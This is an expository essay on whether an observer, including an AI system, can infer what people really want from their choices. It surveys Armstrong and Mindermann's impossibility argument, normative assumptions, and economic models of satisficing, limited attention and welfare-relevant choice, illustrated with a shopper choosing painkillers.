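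*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof that a longer record doesn't help in such cases. The proof starts with two possible worlds that would produce exactly the same records of a person's life, although different actions would be best for her in each. A procedure that uses only the records behaves the same way in both worlds, so its probabilities of choosing correctly in each can't add up to more than one. It must therefore be wrong at least half the time in at least one of them. The paper adds that reliable statements of preference, interventions or justified limits on the possible worlds could make it possible to distinguish the two.

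Interventions can be useful when the observer already knows roughly how people go wrong. According to *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), an observer who sees only actions may never be able to distinguish biased users of an AI system from unbiased ones, but a block of trials with no reward can identify confirmation bias. That result assumes that users update their beliefs correctly before the bias distorts them. Armstrong and Mindermann don't assume this, and their policy π already includes the person's response to every possible experiment. Experiments can reveal more of π, but even knowing all of π isn't enough to separate what the person wants from their mistakes.

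If π is complete, it includes what the shopper would do after reading a leaflet that explains that the two boxes contain the same drug. To infer her enlightened preference from that choice, the observer must assume that the leaflet improves her planner without changing what she wants.

Armstrong illustrates what this assumption involves with a simple machine that keeps pressing one button. When an outsider presses a switch, the machine changes to a second button, and another press of the switch changes it back. Perhaps it wants to press the first button and the switch overrides its wishes, as coercive brain surgery might. Perhaps it wanted to press the second all along, and the switch frees it from a constraint. Or perhaps it always does exactly what it wants, and the switch changes what that is. Armstrong assumes we know the machine's complete algorithm, and all three readings still fit.

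A shopper buys a branded product, reads a leaflet, and then buys the generic version instead. We say the leaflet corrected her because it is true and relevant to her purchase. If it had frightened her with a false story about the brand, she might also have switched, but we would say it had misled her. Her purchases are the same in both cases, so we need information beyond them to judge whether a leaflet enlightened her.

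### Does simplicity pick out the right account?

When several theories fit their data, scientists prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. The observer might use it to reject the theory that a shopper always seeks what she dislikes. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this approach using Kolmogorov complexity, which measures something's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out.

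The shortest program that writes out any compatible pair needs only a few extra lines to compute π by applying the planner to the reward function. A few more lines turn π into a degenerate pair, such as "she does π whatever the rewards" or "she wants only to do π, and does". The programs for the degenerate pairs are therefore never much longer than the one for the simplest compatible pair. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward also takes very little code, so an account on which the shopper wants exactly the opposite of what she really wants is about as simple as the correct one.

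Whether these conversions take only "a few lines" depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct pair is the single character 0 and everything else is very long, so the result holds only for languages that can express the conversions briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also found that measures counting a program's running time as well as its length don't remove the problem.

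So far this shows only that the degenerate pairs are simple. Occam's razor favours them over a sensible account only if the sensible account is noticeably more complex, which is a conjecture for which Armstrong and Mindermann offer evidence. One example is anchoring, as in a well-known experiment where the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A sensible account has to include how strong this bias is, for whom, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

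The paper's other evidence is that people disagree about what counts as rational. In one study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, people disagreed about the rational choice in a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds when they heard an argument for one side. A sensible account of a person would therefore also depend on who wrote it. Finally, thinkers have long looked for a simple way to infer what people want from their behaviour, without success.

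We could also exclude the absurd accounts one at a time, as a commenter on Armstrong's post suggests, using everyday examples. The commenter had picked up a kitchen knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves, which seems to rule out the reversed reward function. But this example depends on our already knowing that people don't want to be stabbed. Armstrong agrees that a few such facts eliminate many candidates, but he expects many others to remain that are still simpler than the right one. Another commenter would require the planner to be good at getting what R rewards, but notes that this tends to pick out goals that are merely useful for other goals. For example, a man who works hard to support his family might come out as wanting only money.

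### Kokotajlo's reply

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues that Occam's razor may be enough after all. He accepts that the degenerate pairs are simple, but points out that a program has to produce π before it can build them. Suppose the shortest way to produce the shopper's policy is to run her real wants through her real planner, and that this takes a million bits. The degenerate pairs then take a million bits plus a little more for the conversion, so the correct pair is simpler. But if some other program can produce the same behaviour in 900,000 bits, the degenerate pairs are clearly simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof doesn't show which of these is the case, and neither does their evidence that a sensible account is complex, since the behaviour is complex too.

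He also thinks the argument proves too much. Physicists explain events with laws and initial conditions. We could build a degenerate theory in which the initial conditions are empty and the only law is a complete list of everything that happens. This theory would be almost as simple as the simplest one, yet few people conclude that Occam's razor is useless in physics.

Armstrong's main answer is that a sensible account of the shopper lets us calculate how much she loses by each bad choice in every situation, whereas in the degenerate accounts that loss is always zero or always the same. A program for the sensible account must therefore generate both her behaviour and a long, irregular list of her errors. That makes it longer than a program for the behaviour alone, unless there is a short way to work out the errors from the behaviour, and nobody has found one. Kokotajlo objects that this begs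 the question, because if he is right then a short way exists. Armstrong grants that one might exist, but counts the failure to find it as evidence that it doesn't.

Kokotajlo's objection is sound on this point, because the claim that simplicity favours the wrong accounts is plausible but unproved. His reply is less effective against the reversed account. A program that scores options by how much the shopper likes them and picks the highest is no shorter than one that reverses the sign of each score and picks the lowest. So even if her real wants are part of the shortest program, simplicity gives little or no reason to prefer them to their opposites.

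Kokotajlo answers that the same trick works on any theory in physics. That is true, but it is harmless in physics because a theory with two reversals that cancel out makes the same predictions as the original. But an AI that takes R out of the account and maximises it will do opposite things depending on which version of R it has.

Kokotajlo notes that physicists also need to separate laws from initial conditions, so that they can say what would have happened if things had started differently. They can run an experiment with new starting conditions and see whether the same laws hold. The comparison with physics fails here too, because nobody can give the shopper a new reward function and see how her old planner would act on it. Paying her to buy the generic changes only her situation, which R and p already cover.

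Kokotajlo himself suspects that Occam's razor will be insufficient. He expects that the simplest description of what drives a person's behaviour will have many parts, and that people will disagree about which of them an AI should respect and which it should improve on. His example is someone who claims to care about the poor but gives little, and gives it conspicuously and ineffectively. We can suppose that this person does care and add a string of excuses, or suppose more simply that he wants others to think he cares. Some people will conclude that the simpler explanation must be true, and others that he has a good motive but is bad at acting on it.

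### Normative assumptions

Gorman and Armstrong express the missing information as an inequality:

H(R, p) > H(π)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. In the shopper example, there are eight equally likely pairs, so identifying the right one takes three bits, but her purchase supplies only one bit. The other two must come from another source, and the inequality doesn't measure how hard they are to find. If we assume that she takes what she prefers, her purchase is enough to identify the pair.

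A normative assumption is an assumption about what counts as a preference or a mistake. It lets an observer choose between accounts that fit the same behaviour. "People always choose what they prefer" is a normative assumption, though economists don't usually call it one. Others seem too obvious to mention, such as Gorman and Armstrong's example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this isn't a good thing. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and that their judgements often agree. No one can make these judgements from observation alone, so people must already share many normative assumptions.

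Armstrong's post *Normative assumptions* looks for assumptions that we could state. One is that people's expressions of regret are accurate. If the shopper reads the label at home and says "I should have checked", we can infer that her purchase was a mistake. Regret about a decision is especially useful because it can reveal a fault in the person's planner, as when someone says she knew a choice was wrong when she made it. Regret that it rained on a picnic shows only that the person was unlucky.

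Armstrong also considers the idea that rational people are consistent. He prefers cereal to curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch, and nobody thinks this irrational, because what people want to eat depends on the time of day. We call a change in someone's choice irrational only when the reason for it shouldn't matter. To use consistency as a test of rationality, we therefore need a view about what should matter, which is the same judgement an economist makes when classifying something as a frame.

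Armstrong illustrates the problem with three versions of the anchoring experiment. In the first, people in a quiet classroom hear an irrelevant number and then offer more for a product if the number was high. In the second, the seller either compliments or insults them, and they offer more after a compliment. The third is like the second, except that they know the exchange will be broadcast to the world. The change in what they offer could be the same in all three, but Armstrong would call it a bias in the first, perfectly rational in the third, and somewhere in between in the second. He thinks we judge this way because of the stories we tell about ourselves, in which pride and reputation are real concerns but random numbers aren't.

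A commenter adds that even the standard demonstration of irrationality depends on a judgement about what people care about. Economists often show that a pattern of choices is irrational by describing a series of trades in which the person would lose money and gain nothing. But she might enjoy making the trades, in which case she is paying for entertainment. We dismiss this possibility because we think people don't generally care about trading for its own sake. That is a claim about psychology, which the trades alone can't establish.

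Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem, because their answers are behaviour too. A planner that makes the shopper say false things about herself is as compatible with π as one that makes her tell the truth. Armstrong considers training an AI on statements that people have labelled as lies or half-truths, but the labels are also behaviour. He still thinks some ways of using people's answers are better than others. He suggests teaching the AI to recognise the main human emotions and the stories people tell about themselves before letting it interpret what they say about their values.

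### How long must the list be?

Gorman and Armstrong think that listing every such judgement by hand would be "prohibitively complex". But Armstrong has argued that a normative assumption can be short even when the preferences it identifies are very complicated.

Suppose we can read an agent's program. We might assume that if one part turns histories into numbers, another uses those numbers to choose actions, and the agent really acts by running the second part on the first, then the numbers are its rewards. This rule is only a few lines long, but it could extract a reward function millions of lines long. It can't work for every program, because no general method can check what an arbitrary program does. It would also find nothing in a human brain, which has no such cleanly separated parts. Armstrong hopes that a more complicated rule, full of assumptions about how people work, might do the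 same for humans.

He has also suggested a shorter instruction. If an AI already understood human concepts well, it might be enough to give it a collection of psychology research and tell it to treat the research as roughly true. This instruction is short because other people have already decided what counts as a bias.

Rules that examine an agent's program use more than its behaviour. In the poker game, we could find out what Alice wants if we could see whether her call came from a calculation about the cards or from her reading of Bob. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that we would still have to know that the part of her program we had labelled "estimate from the cards" really was such an estimate. Variable names might help us identify it in a computer program, but neurons aren't labelled.

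### Preferences about preferences

The shopper may also have views about how she chooses. In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, Armstrong proposes using these views to decide which of her choices are mistakes. An AI would start with her revealed preferences and correct them for bias, counting something as a bias only if she regards it as one at some level. For example, the effect of packaging on her purchase is an error if she would rather it didn't influence her, but paying for a name she likes is not an error if she is happy to do so.

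Armstrong distinguishes influences that people would rather be without, such as prejudice or worry, from standards they want their decisions to meet, such as not changing their plans from one day to the next. The two overlap, since someone who keeps changing her plans is under an influence she would rather be without. Her wishes about either can conflict with other things she wants. She may wish to procrastinate less, but not if it meant losing much of her imagination. In Armstrong's simple version, the higher-level preference always takes priority, and he admits that it isn't clear how to weigh the two properly.

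Higher-level preferences can be wrong too. Armstrong retells a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who chose apple pie over blueberry, then switched to blueberry when the waitress told him there was also cherry. Most people would like to avoid choosing like that, and might adopt the rule that adding an option should never make them switch between the others. But a polite guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake breaks this rule, because which slice is second-largest depends on what else is on the plate. She would probably want to keep her manners and make an exception to the rule. Her wish for an exception is a preference about a preference about preferences, and Armstrong allows for one further level before stopping.

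The proposal will appeal to anyone who shares Harsanyi's view that a person must be corrected by her own standards. But an AI still has to learn her higher-level preferences from what she does and says, so it needs some normative assumption to begin with. Even the order of the questions can change people's judgements of their own values, as Armstrong and Mindermann note, so an AI that asks the shopper whether she minds being swayed by packaging could influence her answer by how it asks. Armstrong suggests that the AI could avoid this by using records it can't affect, such as her behaviour over the past year. If she complained about the price of her painkillers that year but kept buying them, the AI would still have to decide whether the complaint or the purchases reflected what she wants.

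## If we know how a person errs, when do choices reveal the preference underneath?

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer can't work out what a shopper wants because he assumes nothing about how her wants lead to purchases. If he knows exactly how she errs, for example that she takes the first painkiller that seems good enough or never looks past the top shelf, he can work backwards from what she buys to what she would have bought without the error. Sometimes this gives him her whole ranking, but with other errors he never learns the one comparison he needs, however long he watches her.

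### Working backwards from a known error

*Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2012) describes a man who chooses from three options, a, b and c, which he always sees in alphabetical order. On Mondays he takes c if it is available and a otherwise. On Fridays he takes a if it is available and c otherwise. No single ranking fits his choices on both days.

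An observer who knows that the man is satisficing can still find out what the man wants. A satisficer looks at the options in order and takes the first one that is good enough. If none is, he goes back and takes the best. Suppose his standards vary from day to day. On Mondays he passes over a to reach c, so a can't be good enough that day, and c must be better than a. When c is unavailable he takes a over b. Since a still isn't good enough, b can't be either, so a must be better than b. So his true ranking is c, a, b. On Fridays his standards are lower, and he stops at a because he sees it first.

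Benkert and Netzer (2015), in *Informational Requirements of Nudging*, develop this framework by making the frame explicit. They describe an error with a distortion function d:

d(true ranking, frame) = ranking the person acts on

The distortion function is a kind of planner, but one that the observer knows. He fixes a frame, such as the order of the boxes on a shelf, and watches the person choose from enough different sets to see which ranking she acts on. He then lists every true ranking that d would turn into that one. Each is a candidate for what she really wants, and watching her in another frame may shorten the list. (Benkert and Netzer expect knowledge of d to come from other evidence, such as eye-tracking.)

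A true ranking in this sense is enlightened only with respect to the errors that the distortion function d describes. If a shopper falsely believes that branded tablets are stronger, her true ranking still reflects that belief, because Benkert and Netzer don't treat new information about the options as a frame. To write a distortion function for false beliefs, an analyst would first have to separate each shopper's beliefs from her tastes.

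Knowing how a person errs can show that their true preference is the opposite of one they express every time. In another of Rubinstein and Salant's examples, a man ranks four options twice, first as c, b, a, d and later as d, b, a, c, so he puts b above a both times. Suppose we know that whenever he reverses two options, he also reverses the order of each relative to any option between them in his true ranking. His true ranking then can't be c, b, a, d. If it were, b would lie between c and a, so when he later put a above c, he would also have put a above b, but he put b above a. Only two true rankings fit both reports, c, a, b, d and d, a, b, c, and both put a above b.

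### Satisficing and limited search

Benkert and Netzer compare two ways of stopping a search too early. Suppose a shopper's true ranking of four painkillers is c, a, b, d. If she is a satisficer and only c and a are good enough, she takes whichever of the two she comes to first. On a shelf in alphabetical order, she takes a whenever it is there, even if c is too. Without a she takes c, and without either she takes b over d. Her choices therefore follow the ranking a, c, b, d.

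An observer who knows how she chooses can conclude that a and c are her top two and that she prefers b to d, so her ranking is either a, c, b, d or c, a, b, d. If he puts c before a on the shelf, she takes c instead, but only because she now sees it first. The order of the shelf always determines her choice between a and c, so no arrangement can show which she prefers. A pharmacist who wants to put her favourite first needs to know which one it is. The man who chose differently on Mondays and Fridays revealed more of his preferences because his standards were sometimes so high that only one option met them.

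Suppose instead that she shops online and the pharmacy shows two painkillers on the first page of results and two on the second. She buys the one she likes best among those in stock on the first page, and turns to the second page only if everything on the first is sold out. With a and b on the first page, her choices follow the ranking a, b, c, d. Her choices between products on the same page reflect her underlying preference, so the observer learns that she prefers a to b and c to d, which leaves six possible rankings of the four.

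He then moves d to the first page in place of b. She now acts on a, d, c and b, in that order, which shows that she prefers a to d and c to b. That eliminates two of the six possible rankings.

| Rankings that fit her choices with a and b on the first page | Do they also fit her choices with a and d there? |
|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | no, because she prefers c to b |
| a, c, b, d | yes |
| a, c, d, b | yes |
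| c, a, b, d | yes |
| c, a, d, b | yes |
| c, d, a, b | no, because she prefers a to d |

The four remaining rankings all have a and c as the top two. If the pharmacy puts those on the first page, she will never miss something better on the second. The observer still doesn't know whether she prefers a or c, but he doesn't need to, because she will compare them herself.

These two shoppers look much alike, since both buy product a when they would rather have c. But moving products between pages makes the online shopper compare new pairs, while no rearrangement of the shelf makes the satisficer compare the two products she likes best.

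### When more observations can't help

Benkert and Netzer call a frame optimal if the person chooses at least as well in it as in any other frame, whichever candidate ranking is the true one. They prove that enough data could reveal an optimal frame if and only if enough data could reveal her true ranking. Their proof assumes that, whatever her true ranking is, there is at least one frame in which she makes no mistakes.

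The observer can find an optimal frame if and only if he can learn her ranking. If he can learn it, he picks a frame in which someone with that ranking makes no mistakes. Now suppose he can't, because two different rankings would lead to the same behaviour in every frame. An optimal frame would have to cause no mistakes under either ranking. But in such a frame she would act on her true ranking, so her behaviour would show which of the two it was. That contradicts the supposition, so there is no optimal frame to find.

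This result concerns what unlimited data could reveal. In the online pharmacy, the observer found the best first page while four rankings were still possible. But if no number of pages could have revealed her full ranking, he couldn't have found the best first page either.

Even without an optimal frame, an observer might hope to rule out some bad ones. For many errors he can't do that either, because they have what Benkert and Netzer call the frame-cancellation property. For every true ranking R and any two frames f₁ and f₂,

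d(d(R, f₁), f₂) = d(R, f₂)

For example, the satisficer whose true ranking is c, a, b, d acts on the ranking a, c, b, d when the shelf is alphabetical. Suppose another woman's true ranking is a, c, b, d. The equation requires the two women to behave identically on every shelf, and they do, because each takes whichever of a and c she sees first.

When an error has this property, the ranking a person acts on in any given frame could be her true one. Because that frame might cause no mistakes, nobody can show from her choices alone that another frame would serve her better. An employee who always accepts the default is an extreme case, since his choices reveal nothing about whether he wants to be in the retirement plan. Anyone who argues that automatic enrolment is good for him must rely on something other than his choices.

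Where choices can reveal the true ranking, it matters how many frames the observer needs. With limited search and at least three options, two well-chosen frames are enough to find the best first page, unless the page holds exactly half the options and that half is an odd number, in which case three are needed. This is true even with hundreds of products. But the observer must see enough choices in each frame to learn the whole ranking the person acts on in that frame.

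For errors in general, Benkert and Netzer prove that an observer needs at most m! − 1 frames when there are m options, and that some errors require that many. That is 23 frames for four options and 3,628,799 for ten. In these worst cases, a frame may rule out only one candidate ranking.

All of this assumes that the observer knows which error the person makes. Even with only two theories to choose between, he can face Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of the reversed planner. Suppose a shopper buys the branded painkiller when the two boxes are side by side and the generic when they are on separate shelves. She may want the brand and choose the opposite only when the boxes are apart, or want the generic and choose the opposite only when they are together. The observer could infer her preference if he knew which theory was right, but he can't tell because her choices fit both.

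An observer who knows what error a shopper would make can infer her true ranking without knowing whether she makes that error. A shopper who never errs acts on her true ranking in every frame, and one who errs acts on hers in at least one. So if the two would behave identically in every frame, they must have the same ranking.

### Overlooked options

When a shopper may have overlooked some of the products, her purchases reveal nothing about her preferences unless the analyst assumes something about what she notices. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, make progress with one modest assumption. If she isn't considering a product, then taking it off the shelf doesn't change which of the others she considers. In symbols, if Γ(S) is the set of products she considers when the shelf holds S,

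Γ(S) = Γ(S without x) whenever x is not in Γ(S)

A shopper buys the product she likes best among those she considers. The assumption holds for someone who looks only at the three cheapest products or the first page of search results. It also holds for someone who works out in advance which products are worth inspecting, as long as she learns nothing about them from the selection on the shelf.

Suppose a pharmacy sells a branded tablet, a generic tablet and a capsule, and we see a shopper choose from each possible shelf:

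| On the shelf | She buys |
|---|---|
| brand, capsule, generic | brand |
| brand, capsule | brand |
| capsule, generic | capsule |
| brand, generic | generic |

Her choices from pairs go round in a circle, so no ranking fits them. But she switches from the brand to the generic when the pharmacist removes the capsule from the full shelf. If she had not been considering the capsule, she would have gone on considering the same products and bought the brand again. So she must have been considering the capsule when she chose the brand, and we can infer that she likes the brand better.

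Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that, under their assumption, choices reveal preferences in only two ways. If removing an option the person didn't choose changes her choice, she prefers what she originally chose to the removed option. Any other preferences must follow from these by transitivity. This shopper's choices don't settle whether she prefers the brand or the generic.

The rule never applies to a perfectly consistent shopper, because her choice never changes when the pharmacist removes something she wasn't going to buy. She may have compared every product, or she may have noticed only the one she bought. So once economists allow for limited attention, only an inconsistent shopper reveals any of her preferences, even though they usually take consistent choices as the best evidence of what someone wants.

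Masatlioglu and colleagues also describe a case in which the obvious reading of a customer's choices gets her preference backwards. A supermarket sells four products, x, y, z and t, and each aisle holds two. Products x and y are too bulky to share an aisle. The manager puts y and z in the first aisle whenever he has them, and puts t there only if space remains after he has placed everything else. The customer likes t best, then x, then z, then y, but she visits only the first aisle. When y is in stock, x is never in that aisle, so she never buys x while y is available. If only x and y are in stock, she buys y. An observer might well conclude that she prefers y to x, and a cautious rule that the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed gives the same answer.

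An observer who allows for limited attention can correctly infer her preferences from what she buys as products sell out. With everything in stock, she buys z. When y sells out, x moves to the first aisle and she buys x. When z sells out too, t takes its place and she buys t. Removing y changed her choice from z, so she prefers z to y. Removing z changed her choice from x, so she prefers x to z. She therefore prefers x to y.

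### Many explanations for the same choices

The shopper in the pharmacy might not have limited attention in exactly this way. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (Akgün and Gerasimou, 2026) used a computer to list every explanation of the same four choices under three models of error. The first is limited attention as Masatlioglu and colleagues define it. The second is "overwhelming choice", in which the shopper overlooks products because there are too many. If she notices a product on a crowded shelf, she would still notice it if other products were removed. The third is shortlisting, in which she eliminates some products by one criterion and chooses from the rest by another.

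| Model of error | Explanations that fit | What they all have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Limited attention | 11 | She prefers the brand to the capsule |
| Overwhelming choice | 6 | She prefers the generic to the brand |
| Shortlisting | 12 | The capsule beats the generic on the first criterion, and the generic beats the brand on the second |

In the attention models, an explanation is a ranking and a list of what she notices on each shelf. Overwhelming choice gives a different answer from limited attention. She bought the brand from the full shelf, so she must have noticed it there. Under overwhelming choice, she must then also have noticed it on the shelf with only the brand and the generic. She bought the generic from that shelf, so she prefers it to the brand. Under limited attention, she might not have noticed the brand on the smaller shelf.

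Each assumption about attention leaves three possible rankings on its own, but an analyst with grounds to accept both could infer a single ranking, because only one explanation fits both. In that explanation, she likes the generic best, then the brand, then the capsule, and overlooks the generic whenever the capsule is on the shelf.

With shortlisting, even an analyst who knew both of a person's criteria would still have to decide which one reflects what she wants, because the model is the same whether her first criterion is a mistake or a real concern. If she eliminates the generic because she thinks the box looks cheap, that may be a mistake, and her second criterion would show her real preference. But if she eliminates products that upset her stomach, her first criterion matters at least as much as her second.

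Akgün and Gerasimou narrow down the explanations by favoring those closer to fully rational choice. If two limited-attention explanations give the shopper the same ranking, and in one she always considers everything she considers in the other and sometimes more, they discard the one in which she considers less. This leaves three of the 11 limited-attention explanations and three of the six overwhelming-choice explanations. But they discard an explanation only when another with the same ranking remains, so they never rule out a ranking. The three remaining limited-attention explanations still differ on whether she prefers the brand or the generic.

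They then applied the models to two online experiments by the economist Paola Manzini, who recruited people from a social network for knitters. In one, 277 people chose from every possible selection of two, three or four knitted dresses. In the other, 336 people chose from 16 selections of up to five ponchos. Everyone received a knitting pattern, and some also received yarn. About 70% of people in the dress experiment and 50% in the poncho experiment chose consistently with a single ranking. The table covers the remaining 82 people in the dress experiment and 167 in the poncho experiment, and compares them with 10,000 simulated people who chose at random. For shortlisting, it shows the strictest version, in which both criteria must be transitive.

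| | Limited attention | Overwhelming choice | Shortlisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dresses: real people who fit perfectly | 91% | 62% | 5% |
| Dresses: random choosers who fit perfectly | 37% | 35% | 1% |
| Dresses: average explanations left per person | 8 | 11 | 4 |
| Ponchos: real people who fit perfectly | 100% | 62% | 9% |
| Ponchos: random choosers who fit perfectly | 100% | 21% | 0.2% |
| Ponchos: average explanations left per person | 79 | 53 | 32 |

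In the poncho experiment, limited attention fits every real person and every simulated one, so the fit is no evidence that people overlooked ponchos. The model can fit so many patterns of choice partly because the data don't include choices from sets of three. Shortlisting would rarely fit someone who chose at random, so a good fit is stronger evidence for it, but it fits few people.

The averages in the table count only the explanations left after discarding the less rational ones. Before that, the average person in the dress experiment had 1,932 explanations under limited attention, and one person in the poncho experiment had nearly 351,000. But for two people in the dress experiment whose choices only limited attention could explain, a single explanation remained, which gave a single ranking of the four dresses.

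Akgün and Gerasimou compare these models with a simpler one, in which each person has one ranking and made a few slips. They looked for the ranking that required setting aside the fewest choices, usually one or two. This left about 1.5 rankings per person on average in each experiment, and only one for most people. For 68% of the inconsistent people in the dress experiment and 80% in the poncho experiment, the fit was also closer than a random chooser would plausibly produce. By the same test, none of the limited-attention or overwhelming-choice fits was close enough to rule out random choice.

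The attention models can account for nearly everything people did, but they leave many preferences possible. The simpler approach nearly always gives one answer, but it treats some choices as unexplained mistakes. That answer is right only if mistakes are rare and aren't all in the same direction. Someone who overlooks the same dress every time will look consistent or nearly consistent, and the method will rank that dress too low. The same condition applies to people whose choices fit a single ranking from the start.

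### Measuring losses without knowing preferences

We can answer some questions about welfare without knowing what people overlooked. Bhattacharya and Martin (2026), in *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare*, ask how much a price change costs people when each considers only some of the products and nobody knows which. They measure the cost by compensating variation, the amount of money that would make someone as well off after the change as before. They prove that demand data can reveal how this amount is distributed across the population, even if tastes vary in any way and are related to what people notice.

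Suppose the price of a branded painkiller rises from $6 to $8 while other prices stay the same. The share of customers who would need more than $1 to make up for the rise is the share who would buy the brand if it cost $7 and everyone had an extra $1 of income. A customer who buys the brand under those conditions is exactly as well off as when she bought it at $6, since the extra dollar covers the extra price. If she buys something else instead, she must like that at least as much, and she could still buy it with the extra dollar if the brand cost $8, so $1 is enough for her. If she still buys the brand, nothing else she could buy with the extra dollar is as good as what she had, and at $8 she would need more than $1.

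This argument holds whether someone sticks with the brand because she dislikes the generic or because she never noticed it. Bhattacharya and Martin show that for any population in which people overlook products, there is another in which everyone notices every product, but which buys the same things as the first at any given prices and needs the same compensation. The people who overlook a product in the first population are replaced in the second by people who dislike it too much to buy it at any price.

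The measure therefore values the price rise by what each person wants given the products she considers and her beliefs about them, not by her enlightened preferences. Suppose a shopper has never noticed the $3 generic, but would like it exactly as much as the brand if she knew what was in it. When the brand goes up from $6 to $8, she keeps buying it, and the measure correctly records that she is $2 worse off. If she were better informed, she would be buying the generic, and the price rise would cost her nothing. The measure also leaves out the $3 she was losing on every box before the price rise. A shopper who dislikes the generic would make the same purchases and have the same $2 loss, but a leaflet about the generic would help only the shopper who had overlooked it.

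One way to learn how many people overlook a product is to subsidize it heavily. If the subsidy is large enough to persuade everyone who considers the generic, anyone who still doesn't take it must be overlooking it. But this works only if people go on overlooking the generic as the subsidy grows. If the pharmacy offered $50 to anyone who took a box, they would probably start to notice it.

The main result depends on a similar assumption, that the price change doesn't alter which options people consider. This is plausible for parents who have already visited a few schools and drawn up a shortlist. It fails for online shoppers who hide everything above a certain price. In that case, Bhattacharya and Martin can only put bounds on the losses. If at most 10% of people stop considering something because of the price rise, at least 90% lose no more than the largest increase in any price. But the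 rest might have lost something they valued enormously, so the average loss has no upper limit.

An example in *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (Patel, 2025) shows how much the losses inferred from the same demand data can depend on why people stop buying. Everyone buys a product when it is free, nobody buys it at $3, and demand falls steadily in between, so a third of the population stop buying when the price rises from $1 to $2. If they stop because the product isn't worth the new price to them, each loses less than $1. But suppose everyone values the product equally, and people stop buying because each ignores anything above a personal price limit. Then the product must be worth at least $3 to all of them, since some people still buy it at prices just below that, and each person who stopped buying has lost at least $2.

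Patel's measure comes closer to capturing enlightened preferences, because Patel evaluates people's losses by what they would choose if they paid full attention. The measure assumes that everyone has the same preference, so the last customers to stop buying reveal what the product is worth to everyone else. Patel acknowledges that this is philosophically unappealing, because it means inferring one person's welfare from other people's choices.

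## Which of a person's choices should count as evidence of what they really want?

An analyst who models a shopper's errors has to commit to a theory of how she errs, and Akgün and Gerasimou often found many explanations for one person's choices even within a single theory. The analyst can instead leave the errors unexplained and infer her preferences only from the choices he trusts.

Bernheim, an economist who has argued for this strategy since the 2000s, adds that we may not be able to tell what people want even with a perfect model of their behaviour. The same model could describe people who choose the most eye-catching option that is good enough, or people who choose their favourite of the options that catch their eye.

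### Bernheim and Rangel's rule

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d), where X is the set of options and d is the frame. The analyst first decides which situations to trust. They call these the welfare-relevant domain. One option is then better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. In symbols,

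x P* y if y is not in C(X, d) for any trusted (X, d) where X contains both x and y

Here C(X, d) is the set of options she is willing to choose from X in frame d. If all her trusted choices are consistent, the rule is ordinary revealed preference. If they conflict, it ranks some pairs of options and leaves others unranked.

Suppose a pharmacy sells a branded painkiller, a generic and a herbal tea. Both boxes of tablets list their ingredients in small print on the back. On some days the pharmacist also puts up a card that repeats the ingredients in large type. We see a shopper make these choices:

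| On the shelf | Without the card | With the card |
|---|---|---|
| brand, generic, tea | brand | generic |
| brand, generic | brand | generic |
| brand, tea | brand | brand |
| generic, tea | generic | generic |

If the analyst trusts all eight choices, the brand and the generic are both better than the tea, but neither is better than the other. He can advise her against the tea but can't tell her which box to buy.

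He can complete the ranking by discarding some of her choices. If he thinks she hadn't taken in the ingredients until she saw the card, he can discard the choices she made without it. The rest rank the generic first, then the brand, then the tea. But if he thinks the card embarrassed her into buying the cheaper box, he can discard the choices she made with it, and the brand comes first. Her choices fit either decision equally well.

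The rule can't rank options in a circle, provided the analyst trusts at least one choice from every set of options. Suppose it ranked the brand above the generic, the generic above the tea, and the tea above the brand. Then she could never have chosen any of the three in a trusted situation with all of them on the shelf, but the analyst trusts at least one choice from that set. The rule also never ranks another available option above the one she took in a trusted situation. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other rule with this property leaves unranked every pair that theirs does.

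The same approach works for amounts of money. In an example from Bernheim, a man has two tickets to a football game, and the least he would accept for them varies from $50 to $60 depending on the frame. So using the tickets is worth between $50 and $60 to him. He would clearly gain by paying $40 for them and lose by paying $70, but the rule can't determine whether he would gain or lose by paying $55. Discarding frames can narrow the range of values but never widen it.

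The rule is cautious, but it can still be wrong when people overlook options. Masatlioglu and colleagues describe a supermarket customer who prefers x but never sees it when y is in stock, so the rule wrongly ranks y above x.

### Deciding which choices to discard

Bernheim and Rangel argue that we can't settle which of two conflicting choices to follow by asking the shopper, because her answer is another choice that she makes in some frame. Suppose a man plans on Thursday to save his pay and then spends it on Friday. If we ask him on Thursday which decision should count, he will probably favour the plan, but we have only consulted his Thursday view again. We would need a reason to give his answer priority, and if we asked him for one, we would need a reason to give that answer priority too.

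They also consider keeping only choices that are consistent with each other. But every choice is consistent with itself, so the analyst would have to decide how broad a pattern must be before it counts. He could keep only choices between two options, which are simpler, but the person may choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Or he could follow whatever she does most often, but the answer would then depend on how he counts, and she may think most clearly in a rare situation.

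Bernheim and Rangel prefer to discard a choice when there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. They mention American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road, although they know traffic comes from the right. If they step in front of a bus, that isn't evidence that they want to be hit. The evidence of misunderstanding can also come from outside the person's choices. In their work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel cite findings that addictive drugs disrupt a brain system that learns which cues predict rewards. They therefore give no weight to choices addicts make in the presence of such cues.

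Bernheim later defined a choice as a mistake if the person's understanding of her options conflicts with information available to her, and she chooses differently from the same options when she understands them. In his example, Norma can take a red box of apples or a yellow box of pears. She has looked inside both, but misremembers and takes the yellow box because she thinks it holds bananas. If she would take the red box after looking again, she made a mistake. If she would still take the yellow box because she prefers pears to apples, her choice was right even though her reason for it was wrong.

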